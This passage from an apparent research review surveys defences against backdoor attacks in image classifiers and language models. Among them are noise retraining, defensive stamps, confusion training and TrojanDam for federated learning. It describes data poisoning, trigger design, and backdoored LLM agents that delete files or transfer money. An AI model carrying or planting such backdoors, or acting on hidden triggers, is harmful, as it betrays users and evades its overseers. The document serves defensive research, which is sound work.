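Training only selected kernels with 300 OOD samples produced over 80,000 active parameters, about twice as many as training the whole network. After only eight rounds, it was ahead of every other method that used 300 samples. Choosing the top 15% of parameters individually did not work nearly as well. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the way a kernel works as a unit to detect a feature, which lets it express more than scattered weights can.

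These figures do not measure whether a backdoor would fail, because the experiment contained no poisoned images and no trigger. A large gradient on task data also does not mean that training would push the parameter in a direction that weakens a trigger. The link to backdoors is weaker here than in federated learning, because central training has no honest clients whose updates could cancel an attacker's.

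Dai and colleagues report an effect on as many as 140,000 "neurons" in ResNet18, a count that only makes sense if each "neuron" is a single parameter. The network has about 11 million parameters but fewer than 5,000 convolutional channels, which are the closest thing it has to neurons. On this reading, which is an inference from the experiment's design and not a finding they report, the largest effect involved a little over 1% of the network's parameters. That might still be enough to interfere with a backdoor, but it is far from filling the network's spare capacity.

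Large gradients may also partly reflect a worse fit to the task. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. If the probability a network gives the correct class falls from 99% to 90%, the difference for that class grows from 0.01 to 0.1 and, all else equal, the gradients in earlier layers would also be ten times larger. Training on randomly labelled CIFAR-100 photographs, some of which look like CIFAR-10 photographs, could easily make a network less confident about its real task. Its gradients would then grow even if the rarely updated parameters had no new role.

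The network trained only on OOD images is a problem for this explanation, because it must have fitted the task very badly, yet its gradients were small. But that network had never learned features that separate the CIFAR-10 classes. If it treated all the images much alike, the gradients from different classes would have largely cancelled out. Comparing networks with the same loss on task data would show how much of the effect is due to fit.

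A more useful experiment would measure the backdoor itself. The defender would poison a CIFAR-10 training set, train one network on it as usual and another on the same data plus OOD images with refreshed random labels, and compare attack success rates at equal main-task accuracy. The closest experiment so far is Li and colleagues' on collisions, in which learning an OOD task made of handwritten digits weakened an existing backdoor. However, the network learned that task after the backdoor, and the task had its own trigger.

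### Attack success after retraining on noisy images

*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020) did measure attack success, but it used distorted task images instead of unrelated ones. The defender has downloaded a model that may already contain a backdoor and has a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. The defender replaces 10% to 60% of the pixels in copies of these images with random noise, keeps the labels, and retrains the model on the clean and noisy images together.

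Veldanda and colleagues deliberately use a high learning rate to push the model away from what the attacker trained into it. They try a grid of learning rates and noise levels and discard any setting that lowers accuracy on the clean images by more than three percentage points. From the rest, they choose the highest learning rate, and then the highest noise level at that rate.

They tested this on models with very different triggers:

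| Task and trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Main-task accuracy before | Main-task accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixel pattern | 95.91% | 0% | 97.76% | 95.30% |
| CIFAR-10, two coloured shapes together | 99.90% | 4.36% | 87.71% | 83.60% |
| Traffic signs, sticky note | 99.82% | 13.37% | 95.46% | 92.90% |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 90.06% | 3.28% | 95.08% | 93.26% |
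| Faces, sunglasses | 99.98% | 35.22% | 97.89% | 94.18% |
| Faces, lipstick | 91.51% | 32.34% | 97.19% | 93.99% |

On an ImageNet model with a red square as its trigger, 43.45% of attacks still succeeded after retraining, and accuracy fell from 71.88% to 69.14%. Retraining on noise weakened every backdoor without the defender knowing anything about the trigger, but some remained dangerous.

This is only the first stage of Veldanda and colleagues' defence. Once the model is in use, their system sets aside inputs on which the original and retrained models disagree, since many of these will contain the real trigger. It then trains an image generator to add that trigger to clean images, and retrains on the results with correct labels. Attack success fell below 4% for every model. The second stage is not a test of training on unrelated data, because the defender has seen the trigger by then.

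An attacker who knew about the defence could add the same noise when planting the backdoor. Veldanda and colleagues tried this. After the first stage, attack success on the CIFAR-10 model was 25.51%, compared with 4.36% for the ordinary attack, but on the sunglasses model it was 19.8%, lower than for the ordinary attack. The second stage again brought every rate below 4%.

*NNoculation* is good evidence that retraining on broadly disturbed images can weaken an unknown trigger, but weak evidence that OOD mappings can. Its noisy images have their true labels, so they teach the network to recognise a face or a traffic sign despite the disturbance, which a randomly labelled handwritten letter does not do. Part of the effect probably also comes from forgetting caused by the high learning rate and the additional clean training.

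Noise that helps against backdoors may be useless for other purposes. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images as outliers, the classifier soon memorised the pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting other OOD inputs.

### Attack success after training on real OOD images

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a direct test, because it trains on OOD photographs and then measures attack success. The defender also starts with a finished, backdoored model, but has no labelled data. The defender copies the model and randomly resets some of the copy's weights, from 1% in the early layers to 27% in the last blocks. The defender then trains the copy to reproduce the original's output probabilities on clean images. Because these images do not contain the trigger, the copy should learn the original's normal behaviour but not its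 backdoor.

Pang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 models with four sets of images: CIFAR-10 itself, traffic signs, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and 20,000 photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes. The first three sets had 2,500 images each. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over 14 models for each attack, with main-task accuracy in the last row.

| Attack | Before | CIFAR-10 images | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet | Larger ImageNet sample |
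|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 99.93% | 3.00% | 11.30% | 4.47% | 3.03% |
| Blended noise | 100.00% | 4.90% | 6.68% | 61.75% | 11.87% |
| Trigger that varies with the input | 91.35% | 1.96% | 1.62% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| Clean-label | 99.55% | 1.81% | 3.49% | 1.95% | 1.46% |
| Clean-label, wave pattern | 95.09% | 0.91% | 0.98% | 14.58% | 17.79% |
| Warped image | 97.15% | 9.86% | 83.89% | 7.62% | 22.60% |
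| *Average main-task accuracy* | 92.74% | 91.59% | 82.59% | 91.06% | 91.99% |

Training on OOD data nearly removed most of the backdoors, even when the data were traffic signs, though traffic signs lowered accuracy by about ten points. The two large exceptions were the blended backdoor, which mostly survived training on Tiny ImageNet, and the warping backdoor, which survived training on traffic signs. Adding more photographs from either ImageNet source made the defence less effective against the blended, wave and warping attacks.

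Pang and colleagues suspect that some OOD images resemble these subtle triggers. For instance, a web photograph might contain faint noise, or the network might process a plain round sign much like a warped image. The original model would then respond as if the trigger were present, and the copy would learn that response. If they are right, unmodified OOD images can partly activate a backdoor, as the idea of a shared OOD region requires. The same images could then help or harm the defender depending on their labels, because random labels would weaken the response and the backdoored model's own labels would preserve it.

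The experiment still does not test random labels, because the copy learns from the original model's predictions, which carry information about the real task. Part of the effect also comes from resetting the weights. When Pang and colleagues plotted the network's features, they found that resetting only one of the deeper parts of the network had already partly broken up the cluster of triggered images. The OOD images may have served mainly to restore the accuracy that the reset destroyed. Tiny ImageNet is also not entirely OOD for this task. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of its images from their benchmark because they overlapped with the CIFAR datasets.

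*REFINE* (2025) reports an even larger reduction with shifted data. This defence trains a second network to transform the backdoored model's inputs and does not change the model itself. With images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but a different distribution, it cut the success rate of a pixel-pattern attack from 100% to 1.40%, while main-task accuracy fell from 91.18% to 88.39%. Because the classes match, these images are not OOD in the sense that matters for an OOD mapping.

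Experiments with language models suggest that training on other data does little to weaken a backdoor unless the data share something with the trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) considers a defender who fine-tunes a possibly backdoored model on clean text from a related task, such as product reviews for a model that judges film reviews. Fine-tuning only partly undid the backdoor when the words the attack relied on were rare in the clean text.

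*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a more persistent backdoor, a special instruction that made a model reveal the data on which a later user had fine-tuned it. One to ten passes of that fine-tuning did not weaken the backdoor, and the model reproduced the data more accurately with more passes. The paper's explanation is that the attacker's instruction was so unlike the user's that training on one hardly affected the response to the other. Both studies used correctly labelled or ordinary text, so neither rules out a stronger effect from random labels.

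## Overriding a backdoor with a defensive trigger

A defender who cannot rely on unrelated data to disturb an attacker's trigger can train the model on a defensive trigger to override it. Several centralised defences use this idea or a variant, and most add deliberately unusual samples to a training set that may be poisoned.

The defender makes most of these samples by marking or relabelling data from the task itself. Their true classes are therefore among the task's classes, so they are not OOD in the sense used so far. The experiments test a method closely related to OOD training, but they measure attack success directly.

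### Stamping suspicious images

Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue introduced the **non-adversarial backdoor** in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023). The defender's trigger, which they call a stamp, is a black patch of 2×2 pixels in the top left corner of the image. The defender prepares the training set in three steps:

1. Select the 5% of images that look most likely to be poisoned, using an existing detection method. The main experiments select the images that a network learns fastest in the first few passes, because networks tend to pick up triggers early.
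2. Estimate the true class of each selected image, for example with a classifier trained on a small set of verified images.
3. If the estimate differs from the image's label, stamp the image and replace the label with the estimate. Leave all other images alone.

Training then proceeds as usual. Once the model is in use, the system stamps every input before classifying it.

Suppose an attacker has added a bright pixel to 10% of the images and labelled them "airplane", and the defender finds half of these. The training data then contains frogs with the pixel labelled "airplane", and frogs with both the pixel and the stamp labelled "frog". The stamp is the only consistent difference between the two groups, so the network learns that it cancels the trigger. Few clean training images have the stamp, so training does little to make the network change its answer when the stamp appears on a clean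 image. In line with this, Liu and colleagues found that the stamp strongly affected how the network processed triggered images but had much less effect on clean ones.

This method is more direct than adding handwritten letters. The defender trains on the attacker's own trigger without needing to know what it is.

Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 99.45% to 0.52% and main-task accuracy from 94.02% to 92.44%. The defended network rarely gave triggered images the attacker's target label, but it classified only 72.95% of them correctly, because many of the defender's estimated labels it had learned from were wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest classifying each input twice, with and without the stamp, and rejecting it if the answers differ. This rejected 94.37% of triggered images and 3.39% of clean ones.

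The filter works because the attacker's backdoor is still in the network, and an image without the stamp can still activate it.

The method also depends on finding enough of the poisoned images. When the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training set with a pixel pattern and the defender selected only 1%, the attack still succeeded 78.72% of the time. Selecting 5% reduced this to 1.29%. Selecting too many images can lower main-task accuracy. With 1% of the data poisoned and 10% selected, most of the selected images were clean, and accuracy fell from 94.55% to 91.23%. The defender has to choose how many images to select without knowing how many are poisoned.

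### Stamping clean images

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, remove the need to find poisoned images. Their defender has a reserve of clean, correctly labelled images, equal to 10% of the training set. The defender marks each of these with a patch and moves its label up by one class:

$$h(y) = (y+1) \bmod K$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. In CIFAR-10, frogs are class 6 and horses class 7, so a frog with the defender's patch gets the label "horse". The network trains on these images together with the whole suspect dataset. When the model is in use, the system adds the patch to every input and moves the network's answer down by one class, which turns "horse" back into "frog".

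The relabelling encourages the network to learn the patch. If patched frogs kept the label "frog", the network could ignore the patch and still fit every sample. Because $h$ assigns a different label to each class, the system can always recover the original answer.

The network rarely or never sees the two triggers together during training, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such images may confuse it. They therefore make the defensive trigger as strong as they can. The full training objective is

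$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}} L(f_\theta(x),y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{def}}} \Big[\lambda_1 L(f_\theta(x),y) + \lambda_2 L(f_\theta(\tau(x)),y)\Big]$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the suspect dataset, $D_{\text{def}}$ contains the patched images with their new labels, and $\tau$ adds random noise. Both weights are 1, and each patched image appears five times in every pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this gives 25,000 appearances of the defensive trigger per pass, plus a noisy version of each. An attacker who has poisoned 5% of the data gets 2,500.

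The defence also worked when this numerical advantage was much smaller. With 40% of the images poisoned, three attacks succeeded 0.34% of the time on average, compared with 99.25% without the defence. The form of the trigger probably matters too, since the defender can make the patch large and conspicuous, whereas an attacker usually wants to avoid notice.

Wei and colleagues tested both stamping methods on the same CIFAR-10 benchmark, with 5% of the images poisoned. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy.

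| Attack | No defence | Non-adversarial backdoor | Proactive defensive backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 88.74% / 92.64% | 0.33% / 79.36% | 0.38% / 91.08% |
| Blended | 99.61% / 93.67% | 0.34% / 90.21% | 0.70% / 91.36% |
| Clean-label, wave pattern | 97.09% / 93.64% | 0.00% / 90.71% | 0.06% / 91.79% |
| Invisible, different for each image | 94.91% / 93.27% | 1.07% / 90.52% | 0.46% / 91.58% |
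| Warped image | 85.50% / 91.76% | 2.16% / 85.17% | 0.92% / 91.47% |
| Reduced colour depth | 99.34% / 91.47% | 76.94% / 82.86% | 1.90% / 90.43% |
| Patch optimised to excite chosen neurons | 99.99% / 93.79% | 1.16% / 87.41% | 0.58% / 91.78% |
| *Average* | 95.03% / 92.89% | 11.71% / 86.61% | 0.71% / 91.36% |

The non-adversarial backdoor did worse here than in tests by Liu and colleagues, who designed it, and the gap was larger still on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues used a vision transformer, a different type of network, for that dataset, and the method left average attack success at 99.25% and reduced accuracy to 30.96%. Liu and colleagues had reported 0.87% and 62.81% with their own choice of attacks and settings. The method relies on a separate detection step, so a poor choice of detector could account for much of the difference.

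Accuracy under the newer method also varies between studies. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the proactive defensive backdoor to a smaller CIFAR-10 network, and accuracy on an unpoisoned dataset dropped from 91.19% to 82.60%. A small network may have difficulty learning two labelling schemes at once.

A low attack success rate does not prove that the defender's trigger overrode the attacker's. Suppose the override failed and the network labelled a frog with both triggers "airplane", which is class 0 and the attacker's target. Moving the answer down by one class would wrap it around to class 9, "truck". This label is also wrong, but a success rate computed after the shift would count the attack as a failure because "truck" is not the target. An attacker who guessed the mapping could compensate by aiming one class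 higher, unless the defender chose a less predictable mapping.

The network's internal activations are better evidence of whether the patch suppresses the backdoor. Wei and colleagues measured how much a pixel-pattern trigger changed these activations and found that adding the defender's patch removed much of the change. At least for that attack, the patch seems to have suppressed the backdoor inside the network. Accuracy on images with both triggers would be a more useful measure of this kind of defence than attack success.

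### Secrecy and stamping every input

The main objection to both methods is that the defender has to keep the stamp secret and apply it to every input. An attacker who knew the stamp in advance could add it to some of the poisoned images and keep the target label on them. The network would then learn to give the target label even when an image had both the trigger and the stamp.

One reply is that the attacker has to act first. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this the defender's "home field" advantage, because the defender can change the data and the training procedure after the attacker has handed over the dataset and can no longer respond. Liu and colleagues add that the stamp's appearance matters little as long as the network can detect it. A defender can therefore choose a new stamp at random after receiving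 the data.

Wei and colleagues go further by using a patch that an ordinary image cannot contain. Ordinary images enter their network with pixel values between 0 and 1, but the patch's pixels have the value 2. An attacker who can only supply image files cannot put this patch into the training data, even if they know its shape and position. A search through valid images should not reveal it either.

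This protection depends on how the attacker reaches the model. Someone with a copy of the network can feed numbers into it directly, without going through an image file. An attacker might also approximate the patch with pure white pixels, the brightest a file allows, hoping that they have the same effect. The attacks in the main comparison all existed already and were not designed to defeat a defensive trigger, so the results in the table do not show how well the trigger would work against an attacker who tried to imitate it.

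Stamping every input takes little work, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can do it automatically. The need for a stamp is a more serious problem if the company publishes the model, because users then need the stamp too, so it is no longer secret, and anyone who leaves it out is exposed to the original backdoor. Defences that clean the dataset or the model itself avoid both problems.

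### Adding poison to find the attacker's

Qi and colleagues clean the dataset with a method called **confusion training**. It deliberately ruins a network's ability to recognise clean images, so that the poisoned images are the main ones the network still fits. The defender needs a small set of images known to be free of triggers, by default 2,000 for CIFAR-10. The basic procedure is:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the usual way. It learns both the task and the backdoor.
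2. Continue training on batches from the suspect dataset alongside batches of the trigger-free images, which have random wrong labels. Draw new labels at every step, so that the network cannot memorise them.
3. Flag each image in the suspect dataset whose label still matches the network's prediction.
4. Remove the flagged images and train a new network on the rest.

In the second step, the loss is

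$$L = \frac{L_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda - 1)\,L_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda - 1$ is greater than 1, so the wrongly labelled images count for more. They teach the network that the features of a frog are no guide to the label "frog". None of them has the attacker's trigger, so they do not contradict the association between the bright pixel and "airplane". An ordinary frog is therefore likely to get a prediction that differs from its label, while a frog with the pixel still gets "airplane".

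The practical version repeats the second step several times. After each round it drops the images with the highest loss, most of which are clean, so poisoned images make up a growing share of what remains. The backdoored network from the first step classifies the trigger-free images well enough that the defender does not need to label them by hand.

Confusion training worked well even on the two adaptive attacks that the same group designed to make poisoned and clean images hard to separate. The table gives results for CIFAR-10.

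| Attack | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | Attack success before and after | Main-task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 100% | 1.0% | 100% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
| Blended | 100% | 1.6% | 93.5% → 1.6% | 93.6% → 93.1% |
| Adaptive pixel pattern | 96.0% | 2.8% | 100% → 1.4% | 93.5% → 92.4% |
| Adaptive blended | 96.2% | 3.5% | 84.8% → 2.2% | 94.0% → 92.8% |

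SPECTRE, the clustering defence, detected 77.8% of the images from one adaptive attack and 90.2% from the other in this comparison, far more than in the group's earlier tests. Qi and colleagues note that the choice of network strongly affects how far poisoned images separate from clean ones. On traffic signs, SPECTRE detected none of the images from either attack, while confusion training detected 94.2% and 98.3%.

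Confusion training was stable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train. It was also less precise with fewer trigger-free images. With 250 images, it wrongly flagged up to 21.4% of the clean data. The final networks still had at least 91.7% accuracy, and no attack succeeded more than 5.2% of the time.

These results also show that random labels are not enough by themselves to remove a backdoor. The defender trained the network heavily on randomly labelled images, and the backdoor survived so reliably that the defender could use its survival to identify the poisoned samples. The poisoned images were still in the training set, as they would be in a centralised OOD defence that had not removed them. The backdoor's survival fits the earlier calculation, in which images that do not activate a trigger's feature leave its weight unchanged.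 OOD images could still have a stronger effect, because the images here were ordinary task photographs and may have had less in common with the triggers.

### A decoy inside the network

Zhu and colleagues propose a defence that needs no extra data. They add a decoy to the network, a path of two or three convolution layers from the image straight to the final classifier. The main network and the decoy train together on the poisoned dataset, and the defender then deletes the decoy.

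This relies on backdoors being easier to learn than the real task. In the first few passes through the data, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate and lower main-task accuracy than the main network, as expected if it was mainly learning the trigger.

The final prediction is a weighted average of the two branches' predictions. The main network's weight is

$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{E_{\text{main}}}{E_{\text{main}} + E_{\text{shortcut}}}$$

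where $E$ is the entropy of a branch's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The less certain branch has more influence, which lets the main network learn easy clean images that the shortcut has already mastered. However, the same rule would let it learn the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues therefore add four loss terms, which push the branches towards different features and different predictions, keep the shortcut on its earlier course, and steer each branch away from what the other has learned.

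With the shortcut removed, the success rate of a pixel-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.93% to 0.00%, and main-task accuracy fell from 90.46% to 89.85%. The success rate of an attack using a warping trigger fell from 92.27% to 1.33%. On an unpoisoned dataset, the defence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

A simple shortcut does not trap the backdoor on its own. Five attacks succeeded 90.79% of the time on average without the four loss terms, and 0.48% of the time with all four. Removing only the term that keeps the shortcut on its earlier course raised the average to 49.69%. The main network evidently still learns the trigger unless something prevents it.

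The experiment partly supports the spare-capacity account of backdoors, since a trigger can take hold in whichever part of the network learns it most easily. OOD training is meant to occupy that part in advance, whereas the decoy gives the trigger a part that the defender can delete. Both approaches might have difficulty with a trigger as complex as the task itself. Zhu and colleagues expect the shortcut to have more trouble capturing semantically complex attacks, which they leave to future work.

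### Describing the backdoor in a prompt

For language models, the defensive trigger can be a sentence. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Stamping methods, by contrast, need the trigger on every input after training.

The backdoor experiment used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code. Only the requests paired with insecure code contained a trigger sequence. Earlier research had found that training on insecure code can make a model misbehave much more broadly, for instance by promoting anti-human views. In this experiment, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and normal answers otherwise.

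Tan and colleagues then repeated the training with different instructions and tested each model without its instruction. Three of the instructions greatly weakened the trigger:

- The first told the model that it was malicious only when the exact trigger appeared, and otherwise helpful, honest and harmless.
- The second was the same but replaced the exact trigger with "an unusual token".
- The third said only that the model had an unusual behaviour when the user's message contained an unusual token.

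Two control instructions were much less effective. One was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The other was a statement that training was giving the model an unusual behaviour. Neither included the fact that the behaviour depended on a trigger. The defender therefore had to describe the backdoor as conditional, but did not need to know the trigger, the harmful behaviour or which examples were poisoned.

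Tan and colleagues' suggested explanation is that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising. If the instruction already makes misbehaviour after an unusual token more likely, training does not have to change the model's general behaviour as much to fit the data. The learned behaviour then depends partly on the instruction, which is absent in normal use.

A suitable prompt can still bring back this kind of behaviour. In a related experiment without a trigger, models inoculated against the broad effects of insecure code still gave misaligned answers when told that they wrote insecure code. The backdoor experiment also tested only one trigger, a conspicuous string of characters. The instructions worked better when they described the backdoor more accurately, so an instruction that mentions "an unusual token" might not help against a trigger such as a topic or a style of writing.

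### Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

A defender who receives a finished language model cannot make it unlearn a trigger without knowing the trigger, and some backdoors have survived safety training. Lin and colleagues found that triggers they planted clustered with an attacker's in the final layer, and they use this clustering to remove both. They plant two known triggers, then fine-tune the model to answer correctly when those triggers appear. If the attacker's trigger produces the same response as the known ones after planting, correcting that response for the known triggers should also correct it for the attacker's.

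They tested this on three models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using triggers that ranged from a single word to a paragraph. The table gives average attack success rates. The third column shows ordinary fine-tuning on clean text, and the fourth shows the proactive defensive backdoor adapted to language models.

| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Proactive defensive backdoor | Planting and removal |
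|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.60% | 41.47% | 39.87% | 5.88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.98% | 90.29% | 18.13% | 2.92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.33% | 89.58% | 39.00% | 4.42% |

Main-task accuracy did not fall in any of the three models. The comparison with clean fine-tuning shows that further training alone would not have removed most of these backdoors.

Lin and colleagues also offer stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the clustering. They disabled individual attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the text a model draws on at each step. Before they planted the new triggers, the original trigger depended most on layer 18, where disabling a head reduced its success by an average of 40.19%. Afterwards it depended most on layer 4, where disabling a head reduced its success by 93.59%. The new triggers also depended most on the heads in layer 4, so planting them had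 apparently rerouted the original backdoor through the same part of the model.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a defence whose planted samples are closer to an OOD mapping. The defender takes four meaningless letter pairs, such as "mn" and "bb", and trains the model to answer each with its own fixed string of random words. Each pair appears in 1% of the training data, while the attacker has poisoned 20%. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples and on copies of them with the defensive triggers added, training the model to prefer the normal answer to each triggered copy over the random words.

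The attacks made the models either abusive or unwilling to answer. In Llama2-7B, the four attacks that produced abuse succeeded 83.5% to 96.3% of the time before the defence and at most 0.9% of the time after it. Fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples without the planted triggers left three of the four success rates above 80%. The loss in main-task accuracy varied. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, the share of ordinary instructions the model followed correctly fell from 83.5% to 78.0% for the attack whose trigger was based on sentence structure.

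Before the final fine-tuning, the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's response, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the random words. The two kinds of trigger also changed the model's final hidden state in partly similar directions. The overlap averaged 0.25 for the abusive response and 0.37 for refusals, where 1 is complete overlap and random directions overlap by less than about 0.001.

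More defensive triggers are not always better. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Kim and Lee varied the number of planted triggers and measured how often attacks still produced abuse:

| Defensive triggers | Rare token | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Rewritten style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

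They suggest that with six triggers the model learned a general rule to respond specially to anything odd in the input, which would also make it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger. They report this failure for one small model, but adding many unrelated mappings to cover more kinds of trigger could cause it in other models too.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of planting a backdoor from that of removing it. The study used versions of Qwen3-8B that carried out tasks with software tools and had backdoors that made them delete files, transfer money or take other harmful actions. In each of 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues took a model with an existing backdoor and planted a known one on top, using a different trigger and action.

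This first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Among the rest, the most common outcome was rerouting, in which the original trigger set off the newly planted action, but some backdoors survived in full or in part. A defender who stopped here could have a model that still responded to the attacker's trigger, though with a different action.

When both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names or two languages, the original action never survived in full, though it sometimes did when the types differed. A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger cannot choose a matching type, and might do better to plant triggers of several types, although the six-trigger result suggests a limit to this approach.

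Removing the planted backdoor eliminated most of what remained of the original attack. Huang and colleagues trained the agents either to ignore the planted trigger and complete the task, or to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases with the first method and 14 of 18 with the second. An attacker can make removal harder by installing several backdoors together. When models had two to four original backdoors, planting a new one erased only about 36% of them, but removing the new one cleared 19 of 21 original ones.

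An agent that no longer carries out the attack may still recognise the trigger. Huang and colleagues examined which words the intermediate layers were promoting in one agent that had returned to normal behaviour, and found traces of the original backdoor among them.

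## Suppressing backdoors in federated learning with OOD data

Defences that override a backdoor need someone who holds the training data or can retrain the finished model on clean examples. A federated server has the model but no task data, and in every round it must average in updates from clients it cannot check. Dai and colleagues designed TrojanDam for this situation. At the start of each round, the server trains the global model on OOD images with random labels, then sends it to the clients. The server does not need to identify which clients are malicious.

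They chose suppression because detectors miss some malicious updates, and the misses accumulate. In one experiment, 40% of the clients in each round were malicious and the server used FreqFed, a defence that compares the frequency content of updates. FreqFed caught over 90% of the malicious updates at first, but attack success still reached about 40% by round 600. The detection rate later fell below 80%, and attack success passed 90%.

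### What the server has to do without

In centralised training, Dai and colleagues got large gradients on many parameters only when they mixed OOD images with task data. A server that holds only OOD images cannot do this, and it has no direct way to measure which parameters the task does not use. It also cannot wait for a large OOD set to take effect, because an attacker may join at any time.

Some federated defences assume that the server has a small set of clean data. In *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that this contradicts the privacy guarantee that is the point of federated learning. They criticise FLTrust, among other defences, for altering the usual procedure or assuming clean data. When Dai and colleagues tested FLTrust against a blended trigger, the attack still succeeded 76.18% of the time.

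TrojanDam needs only public images whose true classes are not among the task's, so the server's operator has to know the task's classes but does not need examples of them. Under the threat model, the attacker can use any trigger, start participating in any round, and control up to half of the clients selected in a round.

### One round of TrojanDam

Let $G^t$ be the global model at the start of round $t$. The server first builds a "flood" set. It takes $N$ OOD images (800 by default), adds random noise $n_i$ to each, and draws each label at random from the set of task labels $\mathcal{Y}$:

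$$D_f = \{(x_i + n_i,\; y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}, \qquad n_i \sim U[-0.5,\,0.5], \quad y_i \sim U(\mathcal{Y})$$

The server draws new noise and new labels every round, so the network always has new OOD mappings to learn even though the underlying images stay the same.

The second set, called the "shadow" set, takes the place of task data. It contains $M$ further OOD images (300 by default), each labelled with the current global model's own prediction:

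$$D_s = \{(x_j,\; G^t(x_j))\}_{j=1}^{M}$$

Dai and colleagues require the predicted labels to be spread evenly across the classes, so that training on them does not shift the model towards some classes. With CIFAR-10, that means about 30 images per class.

The server then selects the convolution kernels it will train, using the gradient comparison from the centralised experiment. The score of kernel $K_i$ is

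$$k_i = \mathrm{Avg}\big(\nabla_{K_i} L(D_f \cup D_s) - \nabla_{K_i} L(D_s)\big)$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The server takes the highest-scoring kernels, along with their batch-normalisation scales and shifts, until they make up 15% of the parameters outside the final classifier. The classifier itself stays fixed.

If $L$ is an average over samples, the gradient on the combined set is a weighted average of the gradients on the two sets. Ignoring the way batch normalisation links the samples in a batch, the score becomes

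$$k_i = \frac{N}{N+M}\,\mathrm{Avg}\big(\nabla_{K_i} L(D_f) - \nabla_{K_i} L(D_s)\big)$$

The fraction is the same for every kernel, so the ranking depends only on the gap between the change that would fit the random labels and the change that would fit the model's existing predictions. However, the published formula has no absolute value. Read literally, it lets positive and negative differences within a kernel cancel out, and it ranks a kernel with a large negative average last. Anyone who reimplements the method should check this step against the released code.

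Before training, the server saves the batch-normalisation statistics. It then trains a copy of the model, with weights $w'$, on both sets together. The loss includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$L_{\text{server}} = L(w';\, D_f \cup D_s) + \lambda\,\lVert w' - G^t \rVert_2$$

Only the selected kernels and their batch-normalisation parameters change. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.8. The distance is not squared, so the penalty pulls the weights back equally hard however far they have moved.

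After training, the server restores the saved statistics and broadcasts $w'$. The clients train as usual and need no new software. Each returns an update, measured from $w'$. The server clips it to the average length of that round's updates, which gives $\tilde\Delta_k$, and computes

$$G^{t+1} = w' + \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{k \in S_t} \tilde\Delta_k$$

The new global model starts from $w'$, not $G^t$, so it keeps the effects of the OOD training unless the clients' updates reverse them.

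The clipping step needs the length of each client's update, so a server that uses secure aggregation could not run TrojanDam in this form. In one later experiment, Dai and colleagues clipped to the median length instead of the mean. A single very large update shifts the median much less than it shifts the mean.

### Why shadow images can replace task data

Dai and colleagues base the shadow set on a known weakness of ReLU networks, which replace negative signals with zero. These networks tend to classify unfamiliar images too confidently and give them features close to those of task images. If the model classifies a CIFAR-100 photograph as a truck, the photograph probably activates many of the same weights as an image of a real truck.

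To check this, they took 50 images from each of six CIFAR-10 classes and paired each image with a CIFAR-100 photograph that a well-trained model assigned to the same class. When they plotted the features, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images clustered together by class.

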